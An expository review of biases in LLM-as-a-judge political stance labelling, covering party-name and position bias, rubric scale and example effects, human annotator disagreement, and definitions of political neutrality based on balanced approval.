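Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2018) tested whether party names influence human coders. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos, removed anything that identified the party, and then randomly either added one of four party names or left the statement without one. The parties were the Greens (left), the Social Democrats (centre-left), the People's Party (centre-right) and the Freedom Party (far right). For example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could become "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy".

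Ten coders each labelled all 200 statements as positive towards immigration, negative, or neutral or unclear. They labelled statements more positively when the Greens' name was attached and more negatively when the Freedom Party's was. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. The models received the same instructions as the coders, but each model labelled all five versions of every statement ten times.

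Most models were consistent across the ten runs, with alphas close to or above 0.8 and near 1.0 for the Llama models. Different models agreed with each other much less, at about 0.61. Agreement with the human coders ranged from 0.43 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.56 for Llama 3.1.

Adding the Greens' name to statements raised the share that the models labelled positive by 13.9 percentage points, and adding the Freedom Party's name lowered it by 15.9. The published coefficients imply that the models labelled about 42% of statements positive with no name, 56% with the Greens' name and 26% with the Freedom Party's. The Social Democrats' name raised the share by 6.7 points. The People's Party's name made labels slightly more negative, but this effect is statistically significant only after accounting for differences between statements.

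The 13.9 points can't be compared directly with the 22 points by which the Greens' name raised the human coders' positive labels, because the two numbers were calculated differently. The 13.9 is an average over all the statements, including many that are so clear that no name would change the label. The 22 comes from a statistical model that accounts for how favourable each statement is. With the same kind of statistical model, the effect on the language models was 45.6 points. For a typical statement, their chance of choosing *positive* rose from about 14% to 60%.

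The evidence on centrist parties is more mixed. The Social Democrats' name clearly affected the models more than the human coders. For the People's Party, the estimated effect was −0.37 for the models and −0.09 for the coders, in the units of the statistical model. The coders' 95% interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.30, so people may be as sensitive to that name as the models.

*LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025), a longer version of the study, examines more closely the statements that were labelled neutral when they had no party name. When the Social Democrats' name was added, GPT-4o changed 18% of these labels to *positive* and none to *negative*. The human coders changed similar shares to *positive* and to *negative*, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency than bias.

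A test of repeatability would not detect any of this, because the models were about equally consistent from run to run whichever party name they saw. A single figure for agreement with the human coders would also obscure much of the problem, since GPT-4o's alpha with them was 0.68 on statements with the Social Democrats' name but only 0.37 on those with the Freedom Party's.

Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. The Greens' and Social Democrats' names made the labels even more positive under that instruction than under the original.

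The effect depended on the topic. Vallejo Vera and Driggers added the same names to 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly about less divisive issues, and found no systematic difference between the parties. The models therefore seem to use what they have learned about each party's position on immigration, rather than label left-wing parties more favourably in general. A judge could pass this test on transport policy and still fail it on immigration.

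All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges may be more or less sensitive to party names than they were. An evaluator can test a current judge on 200 statements in five versions each, which takes only 1,000 labels per run.

### When a party name is useful information

A judge should use the party name when the researcher wants to know the speaker's position, because the name is good evidence of it. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants," which probably means helping immigrants if the Greens say it and restricting immigration if the Freedom Party does. If the researcher wants to know only what the sentence itself expresses, the right label is *neutral or unclear*, whoever said it.

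Because the names were assigned at random, the experiment shows that names influence labels, but not whether they make the labels more or less accurate. To test that, a researcher could label each statement when it is attributed to its real party, to a false one and to none, then compare the labels with the parties' known positions.

In evaluations of AI models, the model writes the text, so a party's reputation is seldom good evidence of the answer's stance. Suppose one user asks a chatbot for a speech on border policy for the Greens, and another asks for one for the Freedom Party. If both speeches are equally moderate but the judge labels the second harsher because of the party's name, the evaluation will show a difference that doesn't exist.

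Removing the names would prevent this, but it can also remove the target. Nobody can judge whether an answer favours the Freedom Party if it no longer names the party. Replacing the names with "Party A" and "Party B" keeps the target and hides the party's reputation, although other details in the answer may still reveal which party it is.

### Hiding country names from the judge

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of masking with more recent judges. It measures whether language models treat countries equally when analysing possible war crimes and other violations of international law. In one scenario, a country's forces drop a 2,000-pound bomb on an apartment building to kill one suspected militant. One version names Russia as the attacker and Ukraine as the victim, and the other is identical except that the countries are swapped.

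Seven models answered 5,600 such pairs of prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 then compared the two answers in each pair and rated how unequally they treated the countries. It scored five dimensions, such as loaded language and assignment of blame, from 0 to 3 each, so the total for a pair could range from 0 to 15.

The judge might have its own associations with Russia or Ukraine, so the researchers hid the country names in 1,050 of the pairs and had it score them again. The two sets of scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.97. This measure falls if the scores differ in level, even if their order stays the same. When the judge scored 350 pairs twice with the names visible, the correlation was 0.99, so hiding the names changed the scores only slightly more than repeating the judgment did.

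Hiding the names still had a small effect, lowering the scores for countries in conflict or tension by 0.20 points more than the scores for fictional countries. The study's main result is that all seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less equally than the control countries, by between 0.50 and 2.11 points. If an error of 0.20 points applied equally to every model, it would be about a tenth of the largest difference and two-fifths of the smallest.

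This result is much more reassuring than that of the party-name experiment, but the two tests differ. Claude Opus 4.5 is a newer model, it read long legal analyses instead of single sentences, and it compared two answers instead of labelling one. The length of the texts may be especially important, because names had their clearest effect in the Austrian experiment on statements that were otherwise neutral, and a long answer usually contains more evidence of its own stance.

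Abboud and colleagues also measured how much answers vary for reasons unrelated to the countries. When they reworded only the opening sentence of a prompt, the two answers often differed noticeably. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to the difference for countries in conflict or tension and 0.57 for the controls. Without this comparison, an evaluator could mistake ordinary variation between two long answers for political bias.

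A second judge, GLM-4.7, scored the seven models 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than Claude did, depending on the model. The two judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for measuring how biased any one model is.

Two people also rated 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. Their weighted kappa with each other was 0.75, compared with 0.50 between Claude and the people. The researchers chose half of the pairs for being hard to judge and sampled the other half at random. On the random half, kappa was 0.81 between the two people and 0.69 between Claude and the people.

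### Scoring texts with a known lean

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had eight models act out 20 political scenarios, such as a dispute over surveillance cameras. Three judges scored the answers from −100 (completely right-wing) to +100 (completely left-wing). Before relying on the judges, the researchers tested them on three control texts: one clearly left-wing, one clearly right-wing and one balanced. The average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5, respectively.

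The judges can evidently tell strongly left-wing texts from strongly right-wing ones. But all three made nearly the same error on the balanced text, which should have scored about zero, with a standard deviation of 1.59 points.

The scoring formula could explain most of this error. The judges did not place the texts on the left–right scale directly. They rated ten traits from 0 to 20, five of which count as left-wing and five as right-wing:

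score = w₁(t₁ − 10) + w₂(t₂ − 10) + … + w₁₀(t₁₀ − 10)

Each t is the rating for a trait and each w is its weight, positive for left-wing traits and negative for right-wing ones. The left-wing traits include "nuanced pragmatism", with a weight of 0.875, and the right-wing traits include "moral certainty", with a weight of −1. A balanced text will naturally have a lot of nuance and little moral certainty. If it scored 18 for nuance, 3 for certainty and 10 for everything else, nuance and certainty would each add 7, giving a left-wing total of +14 even if the judges had rated every trait correctly.

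This also affects the tested models' scores. In one set of published averages, Grok scored −17.8 overall. Its certainty and nuance ratings account for 7.7 of those points, so over two-fifths of its apparent right-wing lean comes from how confidently it argued.

The other seven models all scored as left-leaning. The paper gives two sets of overall scores for them, one from 24.8 to 38.6 and the other from 14.2 to 27.6. Subtracting the balanced text's score of 15.5 would shift the first range to about 9 to 23 and the second to about −1 to 12. This correction is only rough, because the error may be different for other texts.

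Three texts are enough to reveal a problem like this, but too few to measure how large it is. The standard deviation of 1.59 measures how much the judges differed on one text, not how much the score would vary between balanced texts. The right-wing text may have been more extreme than the left-wing one, so the scores don't establish Khetan and Khetan's suggestion that the judges penalise right-wing views more heavily.

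A better test would use many pairs of texts that make the same argument with the sides reversed, along with balanced texts written by people of different political views. Khetan and Khetan similarly propose pairing each scenario with its opposite. They also suggest reversing the scale so that +100 means right-wing, which would show whether the judges tend to give positive numbers regardless of content.

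### Swapping the order of two answers

A judge comparing two answers should reach the same verdict whatever order they appear in, but early judges often didn't. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) tested judges on pairs of similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5. All the judges had a strong *position bias*, a tendency to choose an answer because of where it appears, and most favoured the first answer.

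In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) repeated this kind of test on a much larger scale, with 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. The table shows results for six of the judges on MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot answers that people have compared in pairs. Test–retest agreement is Krippendorff's alpha across repeated runs.

| Judge | Test–retest agreement | Verdicts changed by swapping the answers | Position-bias index |
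|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.038 |

Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most repeatable judges in the study and also had the two highest position-bias scores. Qwen gave almost exactly the same verdicts each time it saw the same pair in the same order, but nearly one in five verdicts changed when the order was reversed. Repeating the test in the same order would not have revealed this bias.

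Norman and colleagues define the position-bias index as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the first answer. That definition doesn't quite fit the other figures. If a judge always picks a winner and changes 18.9% of its verdicts, the first answer's share can differ from 0.5 by at most 0.095. The index may instead be the difference between the two positions' shares, in which case nearly all of Qwen's changed verdicts favoured the same position.

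MiniMax M2.7 changed almost as many verdicts as Qwen, but in both directions, so its index is close to zero. Over a large evaluation, its errors would mostly cancel out, unlike Qwen's.

In a political evaluation, position bias can look like political bias. If an evaluator asks which of two answers is more helpful and always puts the answer to the left-wing request first, a judge that favours the first position will make the tested model look more helpful to the left. Repeating the test in the same order will give the same result. Randomising the order removes this bias from the average. Judging every pair in both orders, as Abboud and colleagues did, also shows which verdicts depend on the order.

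The answers in this study were about general topics, so the exact rates may not apply to political comparisons. Order mattered more on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark of answers that are objectively right or wrong. The models changed 17.3% of their verdicts there on average, compared with 9.9% on MT-Bench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 2% of theirs on JudgeBench. The researchers also turned off or limited the models' reasoning, which may have affected the results.

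Length was a smaller problem. Early judges often rated padded answers too highly, but the correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Norman and colleagues caution that they tested only one rubric.

### Leaving ties out of one measure

In the same study, the judges agreed with people on an average of 83% of MT-Bench comparisons, but their average kappa was only 0.44. Norman and colleagues attribute the 38.6-point difference to chance agreement, but that explains only about half of it.

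The rest of the gap between raw agreement (0.83) and kappa (0.44) apparently comes from ties. Raw agreement leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, so if both measures covered the same comparisons, kappa would be (0.83 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.75.

Working backwards from a kappa of 0.44 gives the agreement on all comparisons, including ties:

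0.33 + 0.44 × (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.63

Leaving out the ties therefore raised raw agreement from about 63% to 83%, which accounts for roughly 20 of the 38.6 points. The correction for chance accounts for the other 18 or 19. This split depends on the assumed level of chance agreement. If that level were 40%, ties would account for about 16 points.

For stance judges, ties are too important to leave out, because a tie between two answers is similar to a *neutral* label on a single answer, and many of these judges' errors involve that label.

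### Changing the scale

A judge's scores can also depend on the rubric's numerical scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six language models and 12 graduate students scored the same 150 items on three scales: 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks covering subjects such as toxic language, moral choices and the quality of summaries. Both groups could use fractions, so a shorter scale did not force coarser scores.

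The intraclass correlation between the models' and people's average scores was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. These differences are modest for a sample of 150 items, where a 95% interval around 0.853 would run from roughly 0.80 to 0.89. The comparison between scales is more precise than that, because the same people and models scored every item.

The models may not account for the whole drop on the 0–10 scale. The six male students agreed with each other less on that scale (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904), while the six female students were about equally consistent on both. The best scale also varied by task, and for MT-Bench items people and models agreed most on 0–10.

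The researchers also checked whether each model gave equivalent scores on the three scales. The average correlation was 0.96 for moral choices (the task closest to judging political stance), 0.79 for summary quality, and 0.74 for MT-Bench answers. A change of scale therefore matters more when the rubric leaves more room for interpretation.

This study suggests that evaluators shouldn't compare scores from two political evaluations just by converting them to the same range. It did not test stance labels, so it can't show which scale is best for them. Very fine scales may also add little information. Khetan and Khetan concluded that a 20-point scale was too precise because they found that their judges first described a trait in words such as "moderate" or "strong" and then turned the word into a number.

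### Changing the examples in the rubric

Labelled examples in a judge's instructions can improve its accuracy, as Alamr and colleagues found, but they can also push the judge towards whichever label appears most often among them. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that judged whether answers to questions about videos were correct. They changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt.

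| Examples labelled "Yes" | Answers accepted, first dataset | Answers accepted, second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human labels | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three "Yes" examples, the judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more answers than people did. On the first dataset, it wrongly accepted 66 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected only 7. Using mostly "No" examples did not cause the opposite error. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to answer "Yes", so the "Yes" examples strengthened that tendency, while the "No" examples only worked against it.

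The evidence for this explanation is limited because only one set of examples had three "Yes" labels, and that set also had a different mix of question types. Something else about those four examples could have caused part of the increase. Larger models may also be less easily influenced.

A stance judge could similarly favour *against* if three of the four examples in its rubric had that label. The evaluator might then find that every tested model opposes the policy, and repeating the test would give the same result. To guard against this, the evaluator could use equal numbers of examples for each label, then rejudge a sample of answers with different examples.

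### A judge's own family and political leaning

Judges may also rate answers from their own model family more favourably. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* uses the term *self-enhancement bias* for a judge favouring answers it wrote itself. That research concerns answer quality, but in stance labelling the same bias could lead a judge to label its own family's typical wording as neutral and another family's as slanted.

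Some evaluators avoid the problem by choosing judges from model families they are not testing. Abboud and colleagues used Claude as their main judge and did not test any Anthropic models. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both a judge and a tested model. They acknowledge this conflict and average the scores of three judges, which reduces the effect of one judge's bias but does not measure it.

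Measuring it requires at least two judges from different families, each labelling answers from both families. The evaluator can then calculate

own-family effect = (A on A − B on A) − (A on B − B on B)

where "A on B" is the share of model B's answers that judge A labels neutral. For example, judge A might label 80% of A's answers neutral and 66% of B's, while judge B labels 70% of A's answers neutral and 62% of B's. The effect is (80 − 70) − (66 − 62) = 6 percentage points.

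This calculation removes the effects of one judge using *neutral* more often in general and of one model really being more neutral. But the 6 points could come from judge A, judge B or both. Adding a third judge from another developer would help show which.

A judge might also favour answers that match its own political leaning, whoever wrote them. *PoliticsBench* offers a little evidence on this because its three judges leaned differently. In its early tests, Grok 4.1 was furthest right, GPT-4.1 mini furthest left and Claude in between. They still gave the balanced text almost the same score, which suggests that their leanings had little effect on that score. Their scores differed more for the right-wing text (standard deviation 10.57 points) and the left-wing text (7.76 points).

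This evidence is far from conclusive because it comes from only one text of each kind. The researchers also based the judges' leanings on their own experiments rather than an independent test. A stronger design would give judges with different leanings many pairs of equally one-sided texts, one left-wing and one right-wing, and compare how often each judge labels each kind *neutral*. If a left-leaning judge labels more left-wing texts and fewer right-wing texts neutral than a right-leaning judge does, its own position is probably affecting what it considers neutral.

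## How far people themselves agree on contested topics

Most tests of a judge treat a human label as the right answer and count any different answer as an error. This is fair only if other people would choose the same label, but people often disagree about how to label political texts.

### Three reasons why people disagree about a label

Some disagreement comes from carelessness or poor instructions. A coder who skims the sentence "I can't say I'm against the charge" may notice only the word "against". Careful coders can also differ if the codebook has a gap. Without a rule for reported opinions, for example, they have to guess how to label "The mayor says the charge will cut traffic by a fifth."

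Other texts are ambiguous however good the instructions are. Luo, Card and Jurafsky (2020), in *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming*, asked people whether statements from news articles express the opinion that global warming is a serious concern. Annotators used all three labels, *agree*, *neutral* and *disagree*, for the statement "Global warming would open stretches of the Arctic Ocean to shipping and drilling." The words alone don't show whether the writer means this as a warning, as an environmental group might, or as good news, as a shipping company might.

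People's politics can also change how they read a text. For example, someone who accepts the forecast "Sea levels could rise by a metre this century" may read it as neutral information, while someone who thinks scientists exaggerate may read it as campaigning. Both have read the sentence carefully and would probably choose the same label again a week later.

Researchers can partly separate these causes by collecting more labels. Careless mistakes should mostly disappear when the same people label the text again, and gaps in the codebook should matter less once someone fills them. Real ambiguity should divide people who share the same politics, while a political difference should produce a gap between the average labels of two groups. Sirotkina (2026) cautions in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* that disagreement that better design can resolve can't be cleanly separated from disagreement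 that comes from who the annotators are, and one text can produce both.

Adding coders averages out random disagreement but not systematic disagreement. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, attribute random disagreement to causes such as tiredness, and systematic disagreement to causes such as an ambiguous codebook or a coder's stable biases.

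### A small party effect on climate change

Luo and colleagues collected labels from 398 annotators for 2,050 statements, with eight labels per statement. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.54 to 0.64 across five rounds of labelling, below the 0.667 minimum for tentative conclusions. The vast majority of disagreements were between neighbouring labels, such as *agree* and *neutral*.

Luo and colleagues expected people who doubt global warming to be quicker to see a statement as exaggerating the threat, and therefore to label it *agree* more often. The results point slightly that way. For a typical statement, Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other annotators to choose *agree*. If the others chose *agree* for 38% of statements, roughly that label's share of the final dataset, Republicans would choose it for about 40%. Women were 1.04 times as likely as men to choose it, though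 the researchers treat this result with caution because the study had relatively few women.

A difference of two percentage points can't explain alphas this low. Annotators also saw each statement without the surrounding article or the speaker's name, which probably added to the disagreement. "The global warming debate is over" could come from a scientist who considers the evidence settled or from a commentator who is tired of the subject. Leaving out the speaker probably also kept the party effect small, since party names shifted coders' labels much more in the Austrian experiment on immigration statements.

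### Vaccine regret, labelled by all three political groups

In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse*, Stanley, Datta and colleagues (2026) recruited annotators by party and had one Democrat, one Republican and one Independent label each of 2,000 YouTube comments about COVID-19 vaccination. The annotators judged whose experience the comment described, whether that person was vaccinated, and whether the comment expressed regret. One commenter, for example, wrote that their doctor regretted taking the vaccine, which counts as regret about someone else's vaccination.

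| Task | Fleiss' kappa | Democrat and Republican | Democrat and Independent | Republican and Independent | Party difference in label frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose experience | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | Yes (p = 0.0001) |
| Vaccinated | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 | Not detected (p = 0.43) |
| Regret | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.37 | Not detected (p = 0.21) |

Party affected only answers about whose experience a comment described, and the effect was tiny. If the test used all 6,000 labels, the published result corresponds to a Cramér's V of about 0.04, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). With this many labels, even a very weak association is statistically significant.

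The test compares only how often each group used each label, so it would miss a case in which Democrats and Republicans found regret equally often but in different comments. The kappas for pairs of groups would reveal such a difference, and they show no special gap between the two parties; on regret, Republicans agreed least with Independents. But no comment had two annotators from the same party, so the study can't show whether two Democrats would agree with each other more than a Democrat and a Republican do.

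Both studies found much more disagreement than party affiliation can explain. But they asked about fairly specific properties of short texts, and party may matter more when people judge whether a long answer is fair.

### Fourteen political-science tasks with the same three coders

Training helps coders agree but doesn't guarantee it. Sirotkina cites Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) on coding party manifestos as evidence that trained coders disagree systematically and that their disagreements carry over into parties' estimated positions.

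Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested a wider range of tasks without any training. They took one yes-or-no category from each of 14 published political-science studies and drew 100 texts for each. The three researchers, all PhD students in political science, labelled every text without discussing difficult cases. Half of the tasks are shown here.

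| What coders looked for | Average agreement between two coders | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 98.7% | 0.87 |
| Commercial issues | 90.0% | 0.37 |
| Western dysfunction | 88.7% | 0.39 |
| Climate security | 87.3% | 0.43 |
| Fund allocation | 85.3% | 0.38 |
| Gun control | 72.0% | 0.41 |
| Emotive rhetoric | 53.3% | −0.02 |

Only one of the 14 tasks reached an alpha of 0.80, and only three reached 0.667. In four tasks, coders agreed on more than 85% of texts but alpha was below 0.45. Fewer than 14% of the labels in those four tasks were positive, so coders could often agree just by labeling texts negative. Raw agreement was 15 percentage points lower for gun control than for climate security, but alpha was about the same.

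These figures probably understate what a trained team would achieve. The researchers also had to reconstruct the codebooks from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, and some of the results may be due to gaps in those reconstructions. They found the same overall patterns in a smaller test with three original codebooks.

They then rewrote the codebook for one task, identifying statements about an adversary's domestic politics, to give clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. When the same coders labelled the same texts again, alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Some of that gain may come from practice, since the coders had seen the texts before, but the improvement suggests that poor instructions had caused much of the disagreement. Two small language models did worse with the longer codebook.

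Thirteen language models labelled the same texts. Excluding the oldest model, the models' average alphas with the human coders ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 on the seven more reliable tasks, compared with an average of 0.61 among the coders themselves. On the other seven tasks, the models' alphas ranged from 0.29 to 0.44, and the coders' average was 0.28. The models also disagreed with each other much more on texts that had divided the coders.

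Nakamura and colleagues conclude that people and models struggle with the same ambiguous texts, so a difference between them isn't necessarily the model's mistake. The evidence supports this, but readers can also disagree about a text because it is difficult. A sarcastic post may have one correct reading that many people and models miss. Most of the 14 tasks also involve judging whether a text is about a topic or uses a certain kind of language, rather than which side it takes.

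### Perceived slant is different from expressed stance

Some researchers avoid having to find the correct label by asking people about *perceived slant*, the political direction that readers think a text favours. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes the largest survey of this kind, in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans. Respondents compared answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics without knowing which model had written them.

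*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. Republicans considered the slant stronger. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents as a whole thought nearly all the models leaned left. They rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's as the least.

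A later round covered models released by late summer 2025. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Republicans again saw the strongest left-leaning slant, but Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant in three of five major models. The parties therefore disagreed more about the size of the slant than its direction.

One of the survey's examples shows how slant differs from stance. A model from Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish the death penalty. Readers of any party could agree that the answer's stance is against the death penalty. Respondents also perceived the answer as left-leaning, a judgment that depends on which positions they associate with each party. If the parties exchanged positions on the death penalty, the perceived slant would change but the stance would not.

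An answer can also seem slanted without taking a stance. Someone might think a neutral summary of the immigration debate leaves out their side's best argument. Harrison reports Hall's warning that factually correct answers can seem partisan and incorrect ones can seem neutral. The survey therefore focused on questions about values.

Stance labels and ratings of perceived slant need different checks. If Republicans and Democrats give an answer different stance labels, at least one group may have misread it or the text may be ambiguous. If they perceive different amounts of slant, both can be reporting their impressions accurately, so the gap is a finding rather than an error. A judge meant to predict perceived slant should reproduce that gap. Hall reports that language models' ratings of political bias often differ from the public's, but this doesn't show that those models identify stance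 poorly.

### The case for removing disagreement

Classical content analysis treats disagreement as a fault in the coders or the codebook, which researchers should correct before using the data. The rewritten codebook in the study by Nakamura and colleagues is good evidence for this approach, because without it a researcher might have mistaken a vague instruction for a deep difference of opinion.

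The best objection is that agreement can rise without the labels improving. If a codebook tells coders to mark every unclear answer as neutral, they will agree more often, but they will also mark answers with a subtle lean as neutral. Similarly, Xu and colleagues argue that once a model matches human labels as closely as the ambiguity of the task allows, further tuning may only teach it the annotators' noise and biases.

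A defender of the classical approach can reply that any measurement needs conventions. With a written rule, readers at least know what *neutral* means, and critics can relabel the answers under another rule. This reply is strong for narrow properties, such as whether an answer mentions both sides, but weaker for broad ones such as fairness, because choosing the rule may decide the question people disagree about.

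Xu and colleagues try to estimate how much of a model's error is due to the task itself. They have new human coders label texts that already have agreed reference labels, then compare the coders' error rate with the model's:

error due to the task = H / (H + M) × M

H is the new coders' error rate and M is the model's. The calculation is done separately for errors of one step on the scale and for larger ones. If the coders are one step off on 10% of texts and the model on 20%, the formula attributes 6.7 percentage points of the model's error to the task and 13.3 to the model.

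The formula is only a rough guide because it doesn't account for whether people and the model err on the same texts. If both had a 10% error rate and made exactly the same errors, the formula would still attribute half of the model's errors to the model.

### The case for keeping disagreement

*Perspectivism* is the view that some disagreement among annotators is information that researchers should keep. Sirotkina distinguishes two versions. Weak perspectivism gives some annotators more weight than others but still produces one label. Strong perspectivism keeps the whole distribution of labels, such as 60% *neutral* and 40% *for*, along with information about who chose each label.

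Sirotkina applied the strong version to political images, using about 82,000 ratings from 5,575 American adults. The resulting classifier predicts which groups will view an image more favourably instead of giving it a single score. The groups that differ vary from one image to the next, so recording only raters' party would miss some divisions.

If each person has to choose one label, the distribution of labels can still hide which other labels they consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues study this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). *Rating indeterminacy* means that more than one label can be right for the same text. They distinguish a forced choice, in which each person picks one label, from a response set, which contains every label the person considers reasonable.

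Suppose ten people label the congestion-charge answer, which recommends a charge but warns about its effect on low-paid workers. When each person must choose one label, six pick *neutral* and four pick *for*, so a judge that returns *for* is marked wrong by majority vote. But if three of the six also consider *for* reasonable, seven of the ten accept the judge's label.

One of the case studies by Guerdan and colleagues shows how this can change a decision. It uses 200 comments that between 10% and 50% of annotators had labelled toxic. A parameter, β, represents the share of "no or unsure" answers that conceal a willingness to call the comment toxic. If q is the share who chose a toxic label, the share who would accept one is

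q + β(1 − q)

If a comment counts as toxic when at least half of people accept that label, the result can depend on whether people may accept more than one label. When 40% choose "toxic" as their only label, the comment counts as toxic once about 17% of the others would also accept "toxic". When only 10% choose it, about 44% of the others would have to accept it. Forced choices don't reveal this share, so evaluators have to ask some annotators for every label they would accept.

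The main objection to perspectivism is that noise can be counted as a point of view. If two coders choose *neutral* and a third chooses *against*, the third may have a different perspective or may have missed a word, and three labels aren't enough to tell which. The share of coders who choose each label also depends on whom the researchers recruited, so a distribution from a politically lopsided group is no more representative than its majority label.

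A perspectivist can answer that evaluators should collect more labels from a wider range of people and ask some of them to label the same items twice. Luo and colleagues had eight labels per statement and used a statistical model to separate the typical reading from each annotator's bias. This costs more than a single label, but an evaluator could do it for a few hundred answers and use the results to check an automated judge.

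Nakamura and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps one codebook but reports the remaining ambiguity as a range. Suppose 30 of a model's 100 answers are clearly one-sided, 50 are clearly neutral, and people could reasonably label the other 20 either way. The share of one-sided answers is between 30% and 50%. To avoid having people read every answer, the researchers use disagreement between several language models to find the ambiguous ones, then correct the resulting estimate with a random sample that people have checked.

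### Defining fairness by equal approval

If people can't agree on what is neutral, an evaluator could instead look for answers that both sides accept. Stray (2025) calls this *maximum equal approval* in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. By this standard, the best answer is one that as many people as possible on each side consider fair to their view, with the same percentage approving on both sides.

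Stray rejects the idea that a neutral model should never change anyone's mind. Training a model to have no effect on people's opinions would reward it for hiding good arguments and even for lying.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Each possible answer gets an approval score from each side, s₁ and s₂. They first exclude any answer if another scores higher with one side and no lower with the other, which leaves the set economists call the *Pareto frontier*. From that set, they choose the answer with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|.

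Here is an example with made-up scores:

| Answer | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | No |
| Case for the policy | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Case against the policy | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Both cases | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 | Yes |

The refusal has no gap, but both sides prefer the answer that presents both cases, so the method selects that answer. A test that measured only equal treatment would select the refusal.

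Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion and gun control. They grouped people by their view of each issue instead of by party. The prompts came from Reddit posts, some neutral and some politically charged. Five models answered each prompt normally, and GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and another with a paragraph for each side. Participants rated their approval of the answers on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores from 0 to 1.

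Answers that presented both sides reached maximum equal approval most often. The average approval gap between the two groups was below 5 percentage points, and people's approval of these answers was less than 10 points below their approval of answers that took their own side. Approval was lower when the prompt was politically charged. On average, liberals gave more approval to the models' normal answers, except for Grok's.

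Hall's survey had found Grok to be the most left-leaning model in late 2025. The two studies tested different versions of Grok, used different prompts and measured different things, so they don't show whether Grok itself became less left-leaning.

The averages in the study by Stray and colleagues are more reliable than the scores for single answers. Participants gave 29,736 sets of ratings to 1,600 answers, or about 19 per answer. If the groups were equal, each answer received nine or ten sets from each side, which is too few to choose confidently between two similar answers to one prompt.

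People can also approve of an answer because they agree with its conclusion rather than because it is fair. Participants' ratings of approval, bias and fairness were strongly correlated, and Stray and colleagues interpret them as measuring a single, ideologically motivated attitude. The choice of survey question therefore matters less, but people may not distinguish between finding an answer fair and liking it. Still, the answers that gave both sides won wide approval among people who disagreed about the issue, which agreement with the conclusion can't easily explain.

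The most serious objection is that an answer can please both sides equally and still be wrong. If each side believes a different falsehood, a model could win equal approval by repeating both. Stray and colleagues reply that their definition covers disputes about values, such as whether to tax carbon, not disputes about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. This is a sensible limit, but many political questions involve both. An evaluator would have to decide which parts of an answer are factual and test their accuracy separately.

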